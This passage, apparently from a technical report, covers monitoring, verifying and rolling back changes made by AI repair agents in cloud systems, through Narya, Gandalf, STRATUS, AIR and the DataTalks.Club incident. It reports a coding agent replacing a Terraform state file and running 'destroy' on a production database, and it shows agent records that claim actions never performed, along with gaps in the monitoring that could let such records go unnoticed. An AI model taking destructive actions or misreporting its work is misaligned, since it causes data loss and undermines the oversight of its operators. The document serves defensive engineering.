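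If a customer does enable data events, the log records more detail about calls to the MCP server. A sample entry from AWS includes a call's exact parameters, the response and a session ID. The standard CloudTrail entry omits the response for read-only calls.

Microsoft instead marks the identity itself. In Entra ID, its service for managing identities, the audit log has an `agentType` field for whoever initiated or performed an operation. A second field identifies the template from which an administrator created the agent, which helps engineers find other agents that may share a defect. The value `notAgentic` means that the identity is an ordinary user, application or service account. Here too, this doesn't rule out an agent, because one that signs in with an engineer's account would presumably appear as the engineer. Scripts that read the log through Microsoft's API must send a special header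 to receive the value for an agent with its own user account.

### Late attribution across organisations

These measures work best within one organisation's accounts. If an agent reaches another organisation's systems, the log there may show only an unfamiliar account or network address. The agent's operator then has to match that entry to its own records.

Two cases from 2026 show how long it can take to establish who or what was responsible. An intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In the other case, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later.

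Such delays matter because organisations delete old log entries. If a log keeps entries for 90 days, as CloudTrail's free history does, an entry from 18 June disappears on 16 September. An investigator who starts on 31 August has 16 days to find it. The operator needs to keep its harness records for at least as long as the other organisation keeps its log, because that log can't show which run of which agent sent the request.

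## Checking repairs and finding silent failures

A change record can identify the agent, the person responsible for it and the exact call without showing whether the repair worked. Checking that requires a postcondition, a testable condition that must hold after a change if the change worked. Somebody must write the postcondition before the repair runs, because an agent that picks its own test afterwards can choose any metric that happens to have improved.

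### Postconditions and waiting periods

A good postcondition measures what users experience. For the shop's search service, "memory is below 80%" is a poor choice, because memory use also falls when customers can't reach the service. "Fewer than 0.1% of searches fail" is better, but a repair that cuts off all traffic would also pass, because no searches would fail. The condition needs a minimum number of searches, such as "of at least 5,000 searches in 30 minutes, fewer than 0.1% fail", so that too little data counts as a failed check. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents record whether each request for evidence returned complete data. Anyone reading the log later can then tell an absence of errors from missing measurements.

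The waiting period has to be longer than the fault takes to return. The leaking payment service takes two hours to fill its memory after a restart, so it would pass any check that ends within the first hour. A repair that makes things worse should be caught sooner than that, so it makes sense to check twice. A check after a few minutes determines whether the software should undo the change at once, and a second one, hours or days later, determines whether to close the incident.

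### Comparing repaired machines with unrepaired ones

Suppose 2.0% of requests to a shop's payment servers start to fail. An agent resets the network connections on half of the servers, and an hour later only 0.8% of requests to those servers fail. The repair passes if its postcondition is a failure rate below 1%, but a comparison with the servers that weren't reset suggests a different conclusion.

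| | Failed requests before | Failed requests after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with the repair | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2 points |
| Servers without it | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.1 points |

The repair accounts only for the difference between the two falls:

$$(2.0 - 0.8) - (2.0 - 0.9) = 0.1 \text{ percentage point}$$

Most of the recovery had another cause, perhaps a bank's systems coming back online. Without the second group, the agent would have recorded resetting connections as a proven remedy, and it might do the same next time instead of looking for the cause.

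Even the 0.1-point difference may be due to chance. With 10,000 requests in each group after the repair, failure rates of 0.8% and 0.9% mean 80 and 90 failures, and random variation typically changes that difference by about 13. With a million requests in each group, there are 8,000 and 9,000 failures, and the difference of 1,000 is too large to be plausibly due to chance because random variation is only about 130. This calculation assumes that requests fail independently. If the failures cluster on a few bad servers, the number of servers matters more than the number of requests.

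The comparison misleads when the repair also affects servers that didn't receive it, which statisticians call spillover. Suppose all the servers share a database that the stuck connections were overloading. Resetting the connections on half the servers reduces the database's load, which helps the other half too. Errors then fall in both groups, and the repair seems to do almost nothing even though it caused the whole recovery. The table above would look the same if the bank had recovered instead. A third group of servers that uses the same bank but a different database could distinguish the two cases, because errors there would fall only if the bank had recovered. Spillover can also make a repair look better than it is, for example if the repaired servers pass their hardest work to the others.

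Repairing only the worst machines causes a different error, because a useless repair can appear to work. Suppose each server's failure rate moves at random between 1% and 3% from hour to hour and averages 2%. If an agent repairs the servers currently at 3%, their failure rates will be near 2% on average an hour later, even if the repair does nothing. The servers it left alone started slightly below 2% on average and will drift up, which makes the repair look even better by comparison.

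Choosing the servers at random removes this bias. If leaving servers broken is unacceptable, the agent can repair a random half first and the other half an hour later, which still gives an hour of comparison. None of this works for a service that runs as a single copy, where the best available evidence is usually a before-and-after measurement. That limitation should be noted in the record.

### Narya: a controlled comparison in production

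Microsoft built randomised comparisons into the repair of its Azure cloud in 2019. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, Narya, which predicts failures of physical servers and acts before they happen. Narya predates repair agents and uses no language model. Its measure of success is the number of interruptions to customers' virtual machines, mainly reboots and lost heartbeats.

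1. A set of 51 hand-written rules and a machine-learning model look for servers at risk. One rule, for example, flags a server after two internal processor errors within 30 days.
2. Narya assigns the server to a group, and each group gets a different treatment. One treatment blocks new virtual machines, moves the existing ones elsewhere and sends the server to diagnostics. Another restarts the server's operating system while preserving the virtual machines' memory. Some experiments include a group that gets no action at all.
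3. Narya counts interruptions for 10 to 30 days, depending on the treatment. It includes those on the servers that received the moved virtual machines, so a treatment can't look good by exporting its problems.
4. Once a statistical test finds the best treatment, Narya applies it to all such servers. It keeps measuring, and starts a new experiment if interruptions rise significantly.

The second step assigns each server to a group using a hash of the server's identifier and the experiment's name. The hash spreads servers across the groups as if at random but keeps each server in the same group throughout the experiment. The rules may flag a faulty server several times, and if it changed groups in between, damage from its old fault could count against the new treatment.

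The count begins when Narya decides on a treatment, not when the treatment starts. Moving virtual machines can take a while to begin, and a server may reboot for unrelated reasons in the meantime. If the count began only with the move, those reboots would be left out for servers assigned to a move but included for servers assigned no action, making moving look better than it is.

Narya also logs the probability with which it chose each action. Engineers can use these probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have performed on the same servers, which they couldn't do from a record of the actions alone.

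Instead of waiting for a final result, a later version gradually sends more servers to the treatment with the best results so far, while keeping a minimum share for the others. Levy and colleagues used it to test how long to wait for those results. Interruptions fell by an average of 7.12% when the system learned from each outcome immediately and by 8.50% when it waited for the full observation window. They attribute the difference to early results being noisier and leaving out effects that take time to appear.

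Across nine experiments, Narya reduced interruptions by 26% compared with Azure's previous fixed policy. Choosing the best treatment in every experiment from the start would have reduced them by 35%. Narya had been running for 15 months when the paper appeared, but the detailed estimate behind the 26% covers only one month, March 2020, and only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targets. *Advancing failure prediction and mitigation*, Microsoft's announcement, gives the 26% without limiting it to those failures, so a reader could take it for a fall in all interruptions.

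He also describes one repair hour by hour. At 20:15, Narya predicted that a server's disk would fail. It blocked new virtual machines at 20:32 and had moved nine to other servers by shortly after midnight. The server failed the following evening, and the 15 virtual machines still on it rebooted. A stress test then confirmed that the disk was bad. He counts nine prevented reboots, which is fair because the server did fail. If Narya had moved all 24 virtual machines and sent the server to diagnostics that night, nobody would have known whether they had been in danger. Successful preventive repairs leave no failure to show that they were needed, so Narya needs a comparison group in which it takes no action.

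The result of a comparison can also go out of date. For example, a drop in processor speed may at first indicate failing hardware. If a later Azure update lowers the speed on purpose to balance power consumption, a fixed rule for removing slow servers would take healthy ones out of use. Repeating the experiment would show that the repair no longer helps.

Even with randomisation, a single server distorted the results of one experiment. The server had received no action, and cascading failures caused 106 interruptions on it, which made inaction look much worse than it usually is. Levy and colleagues also concede that the interruption count is an incomplete measure of harm, so they added monitoring of customers' support tickets to catch damage it misses.

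Narya is about seven years old, and the language-model agents that followed it have not produced comparable evidence. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the literature up to August 2026 and found no other controlled result for repairs in production. They attribute the strength of Narya's evidence to its narrow set of actions and safety conditions. Levy and colleagues planned to extend Narya to software failures and named memory leaks as a candidate.

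### Adding up small changes

A comparison between groups starts from a known repair, but slow deterioration has no such starting point, and each day looks much like the one before. Suppose the remediation software normally restarts copies of the leaking payment service 12 times a day, and a new release makes the leak slightly worse, raising the number to 15. A fixed alarm at 20 restarts a day would miss the rise, while one at 14 would catch it but also fire on many ordinary days.

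The cumulative sum, a method that factories have used for quality control since the 1950s, looks at the accumulated excess instead of single days:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - m - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of restarts on day $t$, $m$ is the normal level, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm fires when $S_t$ exceeds a chosen limit.

With $m = 12$ and $k = 2$, a normal day contributes 12 − 12 − 2 = −2, so the sum stays at its minimum of zero. After the release, each day contributes 15 − 12 − 2 = +1. Ignoring noise, the sum first exceeds a limit of 10 on day 11, which raises the alarm. If restarts rose to 120 a day, the first day would contribute 106, enough to raise the alarm that day.

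The allowance and the limit determine which changes the method finds and how often it raises a false alarm. The next table compares the lasting rise to 15 restarts with a harmless burst, three days of 18 restarts during a sale.

| Setting | Lasting rise from 12 to 15 | Three days of 18 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 20 | Never | No alarm |
| $k = 2$, limit 10 | Day 11 | False alarm on day 3 |
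| $k = 2$, limit 20 | Day 21 | No alarm |
| $k = 1$, limit 10 | Day 6 | False alarm on day 3 |
| $k = 3$, limit 10 | Never | No alarm |

Raising the limit avoids the false alarm but doubles the delay. Raising the allowance also avoids it, but a rise of three restarts a day would then go undetected, however long it lasted. The right setting depends on the smallest rise that would matter, which engineers could work out for the payment service from the number of failed payments each restart causes.

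False alarms multiply with the number of things an operator watches. If each detector raises one false alarm every 200 days, an operator with 1,000 detectors will get about five a day, and engineers will soon stop investigating them. It helps to treat these alarms as non-urgent, because after 11 days of slow deterioration a few more hours rarely matter. They can open a ticket for the next working day instead of waking someone up, and they should not trigger another automatic restart.

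A fault can go undetected if it raises the normal level $m$. Many monitoring systems recalculate $m$ from recent data, which suits a growing business. But if $m$ were the average of the previous seven days, it would climb towards 15 within a week of the release. The leak would then count as normal, and the sum would never get above 2. Engineers can avoid this by setting $m$ from a period they have checked and changing it only deliberately. Dividing the restarts by the number of payments also keeps business growth from triggering the alarm.

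### Drift checks, test requests and heartbeats

A cumulative sum can detect only harm that changes a metric someone already collects. Three other checks test for failures directly instead of relying on symptoms in the usual metrics.

The first compares the declared configuration with the actual one. Terraform can list the differences between its files and the live infrastructure without applying anything, so a scheduled job can report them every night. This would catch the firewall port an agent opened during an investigation and left open, provided the file lists all the firewall's rules.

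A nightly Terraform check would miss a database that the agent had created by calling the control plane directly, because Terraform compares only the resources it manages and nobody had declared that database. It would also miss a port that opens at noon and closes at four. If the agent wrote a harmful setting into the Terraform file itself, the check would find no difference because the infrastructure would match the file.

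Drift checks also raise false alarms. An autoscaler, for example, changes the number of servers all day, and each change looks like drift. Engineers usually tell Terraform to ignore that field, but then the check also stops reporting changes an agent makes to it. Ignoring fewer fields means more false alarms, but the list is worth reviewing whenever an agent gets new permissions.

Synthetic requests are the second check. A program outside the system acts as a customer and, once a minute, searches for a known product or makes a small test payment. This would catch payment failures after the service was redeployed as "payments-v2", which left the old alert without data. The test payment goes to the shop's public address, so the check works whatever the service behind it is called.

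Synthetic requests are weak against faults that affect only some customers. If 2% of all requests fail at random, the chance that at least one of 60 test requests fails within an hour is

$$1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 70\%$$

Many teams wait for three test requests in a row to fail before they raise an alarm, to avoid reacting to a brief network fault. If 2% of requests fail at random, three in a row will all fail about 8 times in a million, so the alarm would almost never fire. If the fault affects only customers with a saved card, and the test customer has none, the test won't detect it.

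The test request should take the same path as a real one as far as possible. Test payments are often marked so that accountants can exclude them. If the software uses that mark to skip the call to the bank, the test will keep passing even when the connection to the bank is down.

The third check is a heartbeat alarm, which fires when an expected message doesn't arrive. For example, a nightly backup job sends a signal when it finishes, and a separate monitor raises the alarm if 26 hours pass without one. This would detect the problem if an agent disabled the job to free up a busy disk. An alert on failed backups would miss it, because a disabled job produces no errors.

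A heartbeat check doesn't detect a job that runs on schedule but does nothing useful. If an agent changed a backup job's source folder to an empty one, the job would finish early and still send its signal every night. Similarly, in the Azure case of gray failure, a virtual machine's heartbeats kept arriving after it had lost most of its network traffic. The signal is more informative if the job sends it only after checking its own work, for example by restoring a few files and comparing them with the originals. The job can also include the backup's size in the signal so that the monitor can check it.

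The remediation software and the telemetry pipelines that other checks rely on each need a heartbeat. A service that depends on regular restarts can fail within hours if the remediation software stops performing them. Levy and colleagues report that Narya once missed a change in the format of several critical operating-system signals. A separate monitor caught the problem, and engineers then had to patch Narya. The monitor that waits for heartbeats should run outside the system it watches, because an outage in a shared cloud region can stop both the job and the alarm.

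### Comparing the agent's record with the control plane's log

The agent's change record and the control plane's audit log cover the same calls, so each can reveal calls missing from the other. Software can match the entries by request ID. If an agent's record for one week contains 412 calls that change something and the audit log contains 415 such calls under the agent's role, at least three calls made under that role are missing from the agent's record.

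| Where the calls appear | Number | Likely meaning | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both | 409 | The agent made the call it recorded | Different parameters in the two entries |
| Only in the audit log | 6 | Someone or something made an unrecorded change under the agent's role | Automatic retries, if the harness saved only the last request ID |
| Only in the agent's record | 3 | The agent claimed a call that it did not make | Late log entries, and operations that the log doesn't cover |

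The totals differ by only three, although nine calls need an explanation. The totals would even match if there were as many unrecorded calls as false claims.

Calls often go unrecorded when an agent runs a shell script, because its record may contain only one entry for the whole script. An engineer can usually match the script's calls to that entry by time and role, but the record should have listed each one. A call that matches no entry is more serious, because another program or person may have the agent's credentials.

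The record may claim a call that has no log entry, such as "took a snapshot of the database before deleting it". If the snapshot doesn't exist, the engineers need to know before they rely on it. Such claims should be rare when the harness writes the record from the control plane's responses, but they are more likely when the model writes it, since the model can record a planned action as completed. Engineers should confirm that the log covers that type of operation before calling the claim false. CloudTrail, for example, omits data events by default.

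When a call in the record matches one in the log, the check also needs to compare their parameters. The request IDs can match even though the change is wrong, for example if the record gives a new memory limit of 2 GB and the log gives 20 GB.

The comparison only works if the agent has its own role. If it shares Dana Ruiz's role, everything she does by hand will look like an unrecorded call by the agent. The comparison job should run about a day later, once delayed log entries have arrived, and under an account the agent can't use. An action missing from both records, such as a restart from a shell, may still appear in the server's own logs.

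### Finding the change behind an alert

When an alert fires, engineers often start by asking what changed just before it, and the list is usually long. In an organisation that makes 50 changes an hour, about 50 will have been made in the hour before any alert, whether or not one of them caused the problem. Being on the list is therefore very weak evidence that a change is responsible. If only one change in 25 touches the failing service or something it depends on, a map of dependencies shortens the list to about two, but an incomplete map can also remove the change that caused the problem.

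Finding the cause of a slow failure means searching a different period. In the payment example, the cumulative sum triggers the alarm on day 11. The hour before the alarm contains 50 changes, none of which caused the failure, and the whole period since the release contains more than 12,000. The sum was last at zero the day before the release, which suggests that the deterioration began the next day. Searching only that day cuts the list to about 1,200 changes. With noisy data, the last zero gives only a rough date for the start of the deterioration.

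Machines that receive the same update at different times provide much better evidence. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft used them to find harmful updates in Azure, which had more than 300 deployments a day. The system, also called Gandalf, had been in production for over 18 months when the paper appeared.

Gandalf first looks for unusual faults. It forecasts the hourly count of each type of fault from the past 30 days and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. The margin has to be wide because checking more than 2,000 types every hour makes more than 48,000 checks a day. If the counts followed a normal distribution, a margin of two standard deviations would flag about 2,200 counts a day by chance, while a margin of four would flag about three.

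Gandalf then compares the time of each fault with the time at which each update reached the same machine. A fault that follows an update is a vote against the update. A fault that came before the update is a veto, since the update can't have caused it. The score for an update is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \log\frac{P_i - B + 1}{B + 1}$$

where $P_i$ is the number of votes in window $i$ and $B$ is the number of vetoes in the 72 hours before the update. The four windows cover the first hour after the update, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours and all the time since. Their weights $w_i$ are 8, 4, 2 and 1. A window counts only if it has more votes than there are vetoes.

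Suppose 40 machines develop a fault within an hour of receiving update A. They had received update B two days earlier, and each update has five vetoes. For A, each of the four windows contains 40 votes, so the weights add up to 15. For B, only the last two windows contain any votes, so the weights add up to 3. The logarithm is the same for both, so A scores five times as high as B. If A had 40 vetoes as well as 40 votes, its score would be zero, because the fault would have been just as common before the update.

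A further check measures what share of the machines with the fault developed it while the update was being deployed. If the share is below 80%, Gandalf stops treating the update as a possible cause. Li and colleagues report that this check raised precision, the share of alarms that are correct, by 77%. They say it helps because many updates go out at about the same time. Finally, a classifier trained on past deployments uses the number of machines and customers affected by the fault to decide whether to stop the update.

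Gandalf runs a fast and a slow version of this analysis. The fast version covers the hour before and after each update and produces a decision in about five minutes. The slow one covers 30 days and takes about three hours. The longer window helped when a network update crashed servers 24 to 72 hours after reaching them. Gandalf identified that update as the cause even though many others were in progress on the same machines.

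Gandalf once stopped an update to Azure's compute service in the canary regions, a small part of the cloud that receives changes early, because a different component had begun to fail. The team behind the update thought the failures were unrelated and had the stop overridden. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage for the same reason, and the team then found the fault in its own code.

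Li and colleagues report that their system caught 155 critical failures early in updates to the software on Azure's host machines over eight months in 2018. Precision was 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. Recall usually means the share of bad updates caught, but they report 100% recall on the basis that no bad update caused a high-impact outage. A bad update whose harm nobody noticed would not lower that figure, so it is little evidence that the system catches silent failures.

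Gandalf's results for control-plane updates are harder to reconcile. It raised 39 alarms over more than 1,200 deployments. Two of the alarms were false, and it missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 bad updates, a recall of about 95%, but the paper reports 99.8%. That figure matches the share of approved updates that were sound. Because bad updates are rare, a system that approved everything would score about 97% on this measure.

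These results also depended on engineers' knowledge, because teams could give some types of fault more weight than others. In a test on control-plane updates from early 2019, removing these weights for new types of fault reduced recall by 73.2% and precision by only 1.8%.

Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* presents Gandalf as one of several safeguards, alongside pre-deployment tests, a safe deployment policy and local watchdogs. More recent systems add language models. Zhao and colleagues describe one, SCELM, which assesses changes by combining several kinds of data about them with retrieved knowledge. It has eleven months of recorded operation, but no direct measurement of whether operations improved.

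Gandalf's errors show how much the search depends on its records. It missed the two control-plane problems, one because the logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty component reported only a general timeout. In a third case, a faulty update to a helper program on the machine deleted an important folder. Nothing failed until a customer's operating-system update tried to use the folder, and Gandalf incorrectly attributed the failure to the customer's update.

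An unrecorded change makes this kind of error likely. If an agent deletes a folder from a shell and no log records it, the deletion won't be among the 50 candidates, but one of them will probably look plausible enough for an engineer to roll it back. Before choosing one, she should add any calls that appear only in the control plane's log, and consider that the real cause may not be on the list.

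## Undoing a change and recovering from one that cannot be undone

Once engineers know which change caused the harm, they can try to roll it back, returning the system to its state before the change. A rollback is also a change, and it can cause a second incident if it relies on an incomplete record.

### What a rollback needs from the record

Suppose an agent scales a payment service from 4 copies to 8 because payments are slow. It saves the old number and will undo the change if the average response time over the next 15 minutes misses the target. After ten minutes payments are still slow, so an engineer raises the number to 10, which solves the problem. But the average still includes the ten slow minutes, so the check fails. The agent then restores the saved number, which cuts the service from 10 copies to 4 at its busiest time.

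The agent had the correct earlier state but no information about a later change someone else had made to the same setting. Subtracting the four copies it had added would give 6, a number nobody chose. The agent should restore 4 only if the setting still has the version that its own write produced. This is the same version check that protects ordinary writes. If the version has changed, the agent should leave the setting alone and tell the engineer. Comparing only the value isn't enough, because an engineer may have tried 10 and then deliberately gone back to 8.

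To roll back several changes, the software also needs a record of their order. Suppose an agent creates a new database account, switches the payment service to it and removes the old account. To undo this, the software has to recreate the old account, switch the service back and then remove the new account. If it undid the first change first, it would remove the account the service was still using, and payments would fail.

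*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for automated repair, keeps a journal of each repair's start, completed actions and outcome. Few agents keep such records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it found. It points out that a system can undo an action only if it recorded a handle for undoing it when it acted.

### STRATUS and its guarantee

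Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a repair system for Kubernetes that can undo its changes, and defined a safety guarantee for it. The system has four agents. A detection agent looks for failures and a diagnosis agent looks for their location and cause, both with read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and carries out repairs, and an undo agent reverses them. Fixed program logic determines which agent runs next.

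Each repair attempt is a transaction:

1. The mitigation agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS compares the severity of the failure before and after. If severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The severity of a state $s$ is a weighted sum:

$$\mu(s) = w_1 \times \text{alerts} + w_2 \times \text{broken service agreements} + w_3 \times \text{unhealthy nodes}$$

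The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Transactional Non-Regression (TNR) guarantees that $\mu(s) \leq \mu(s_0)$ for every state $s$ visible outside a running transaction, where $s_0$ is the state in which STRATUS detected the failure.

The proof shows step by step that the visible severity can't rise above its initial level. Reading doesn't change the system, so severity stays the same. The rule in step 3 prevents a transaction from keeping its changes if they raised severity. A transaction that fails returns the system to where it started.

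In one of the paper's examples, the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent restores the original state, which has a severity of 15. The other agents see only the severity of 15 before and after these steps, but customers experience the increases to 24 and 30.

### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, both of which plant faults in live test systems. They compared it with three agents on AIOpsLab and with ITBench's own agent, whose scores they took from the ITBench paper.

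| System | Model | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | GPT-4o | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| AOL-agent | GPT-4o | 46.2% | not tested |
| Flash | GPT-4o | 38.5% | not tested |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 23.1% | not tested |
| ITB-agent | GPT-4o | not tested | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| STRATUS | GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 19.4% |

STRATUS can undo a failed attempt and try again up to nine times. Chen and colleagues switched off parts of this mechanism to measure how much it helps.

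| STRATUS with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

Undo raised the number of problems solved on AIOpsLab from three to nine. Without it, each new attempt had to start with any damage the last one had caused. Undo did not change the score on ITBench, largely because of a flaw in the benchmark. In eight problems, the program that injects faults didn't recognise new pods, so restarting the affected pods removed the planted fault, whereas a real misconfiguration would survive a restart.

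In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the STRATUS team, tested STRATUS on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate in the test. The researchers attribute this to undo and retry, but Claude Code, a general coding agent, reached 75.6% with the same model. When they added unrelated disturbances, such as pods that crashed and recovered by themselves, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. It is therefore unclear how much STRATUS's undo mechanism still adds with stronger models.

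### Where the assumptions fail

TNR depends on three assumptions: only one agent writes at a time, undo restores the recorded state exactly, and each transaction has a limited number of commands.

STRATUS enforces the first with a lock, but the lock applies only to its own agents. An engineer or an autoscaler can change the system without acquiring it, as the engineer did when she set the payment service to 10 copies. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) proposes a wider lock through CloudWeaver, a system that intercepts agents' cloud operations and locks the resources they touch. A blocked agent receives a report that lists the conflicting resources and the purpose of the transaction holding them. CloudWeaver can't coordinate operations that bypass it.

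For the second assumption, STRATUS saves the earlier state of each Kubernetes object it changes and restores these states in reverse order. It rejects commands that have no undo, and it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. But a Kubernetes object describes how a service should run, so restoring it doesn't recover failed payments or data that a killed process held in memory. *CoAgent* argues that the agent framework alone can't reverse the side effects of a process in a live cluster. Chen and colleagues also concede that perfect undo remains difficult in practice where applications have their own state or interact with outside systems.

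The third assumption limits the number of commands but not the harm they can do. One command can delete a database, and 20 slow ones can keep customers waiting. Chen and colleagues chose the limit because success rates levelled off after about 15 steps, so it is based on the agent's performance, not on how much damage a service can tolerate.

The proof also assumes that the system stays unchanged while the agents only read from it, but a real fault can get worse during that time. The severity formula misses silent failures. If an agent frees space on a full disk by deleting backups, and the command filter fails to stop it, the disk alert clears and severity falls, so STRATUS would keep the change.

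### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if a second action cancels it exactly, and compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can bring the system to an acceptable state. It calls an action irreversible if no such follow-up action exists or if taking one would take too many resources.

| Class | Infrastructure example | Way back | What remains |
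|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Raising a memory limit from 1 GB to 2 GB | Set it to 1 GB again | The setting is as before, but the service has restarted twice |
| Compensable | Resending a queue of payments, some of which had already gone through | Refund the duplicates | Two charges and a refund on customers' statements |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a database | None | Permanent data loss |

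*AtomicFaaS* (2026) explains that a database can undo its own unfinished transactions because it owns all the data they touch. Repair software doesn't own the bank's records, so it can only compensate for its changes. The standard method, called a saga, pairs each step with a compensating step and runs the compensations in reverse order if a later step fails. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, for example, any repair that diverts traffic from a server must include the step that sends the traffic back. The paper also warns that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it.

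The class of a change depends on the system's state as well as the command. Deleting one copy of a search service is harmless if Kubernetes starts another. Deleting a database is compensable while a backup exists, but becomes irreversible once the backup expires, for example after seven days. Software that relies on a fixed list of safe commands would not account for the system's state.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a class for partly compensable actions and requires explicit authorisation for actions that nothing can compensate. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that cloud services themselves declare whether each operation is reversible and what its inverse is. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends that the screen where users approve a rollback mark the effects that the software can't undo, so that they don't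 assume everything will return to normal.

### Snapshots, delayed deletion and separate backups

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment, and anything written later is missing from it. If a system takes a snapshot at 2 AM and an agent deletes the database at 11 PM the same day, restoring the snapshot does not recover the last 21 hours of data. Snapshots also copy existing damage. If a repair has been corrupting records for ten days and the company keeps seven daily snapshots, all seven contain corrupted records.

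With delayed deletion, the control plane hides a resource and erases it only after a waiting period, during which an operator can restore it. STRATUS's move to a backup volume works similarly. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time and the agent can't shorten the waiting period or empty the backup volume.

Neither measure is enough if the agent's credentials also allow it to delete the copies. It is safer to keep backups in a separate account that the agent can't access. A backup program can have permission to add copies there but not to overwrite or delete them. Deleting the original also shouldn't automatically delete the backups, as it did in the following case.

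### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026, the AI coding agent Claude Code deleted the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club's course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. The platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata.

The deletion depended on Terraform's state file, which lists the resources Terraform manages. Terraform uses this file to work out which parts of the declared configuration already exist, and its `destroy` command deletes the resources listed there.

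1. Grigorev wanted to host a second website on the same Terraform setup, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate.
2. He was using a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform concluded that nothing existed and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
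3. He told Claude to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder, including its state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it.
4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which he didn't notice.
5. Claude then said it would use `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and let it run.

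Without a state file, Terraform had no record of the live platform and built duplicates. The old state file listed the live platform but couldn't have listed duplicates made later on another computer. Claude's argument for `destroy` made sense for the state file that the old one had replaced, but with the old file the command deleted the platform.

Fortune identifies the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but it left production intact. The deletion also required the swapped file and a destructive command that nobody checked against a list of its targets. Grigorev blames himself and says he relied too much on the agent.

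The automated snapshots disappeared along with the database. Around midnight he upgraded his AWS support plan, which adds about 10% to his bill, and support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He doesn't explain why AWS still had this copy, so other customers can't assume it will have one for them.

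Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, created backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and turned on deletion protection. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it. This tests whether the backup opens, but comparing its row counts with the previous day's would reveal more. He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. This matters because, as he notes, someone can still switch off deletion protection from the command line, and an agent with sufficient permissions could too.

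### AIR: repair rules for incidents caused by agents

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent look for harm after its own actions and repair it. Developers write rules with three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes an incident in plain language, and remediation instructions for the agent. For example, one rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. It checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file to an unprotected folder, and if so, the agent deletes the copy and looks for others.

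After a repair, AIR ends the task and has the agent write a second rule, which blocks similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent. They gave the agents risky tasks, counted those that led to an incident, and judged by hand whether AIR had detected and repaired it. Adding up the results for each category gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired, where repair was possible |
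|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 of 143 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 of 47 |

For the code agent, repair didn't apply in 18 of the 25 categories, which contain 445 of the 567 incidents and include the deletion of sensitive files. In such cases AIR can only try to prevent the incident from happening again.

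AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, although the browser agent failed to finish 27 of its 35 tasks. The checks made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer. The high detection rates also depended on developers who knew the risk categories in advance. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, the detection rate for the code agent fell to 84.6%, and some rules called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

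None of the tests involved cloud infrastructure. A rule checking for missing production resources might have detected the DataTalks.Club deletion within seconds, but by then the snapshots had also disappeared from Grigorev's account.

### Rebuilding a timeline from partial logs

Before engineers undo anything, they need to know what happened and in what order, and the logs often have gaps. Suppose a search service loses its index, the set of files it searches, during the night. The investigator collects these entries:

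| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | Backup job | Index complete, 40 GB |
| 01:20 | Audit log | Last entry before a gap |
| 01:35 | Agent's record | Deleted temporary files from the same storage |
| 01:42 | Request trace | A search read the index successfully |
| 02:05 | Audit log | Entries resume, with no later deletion |
| 02:10 | Alert | Searches failing |

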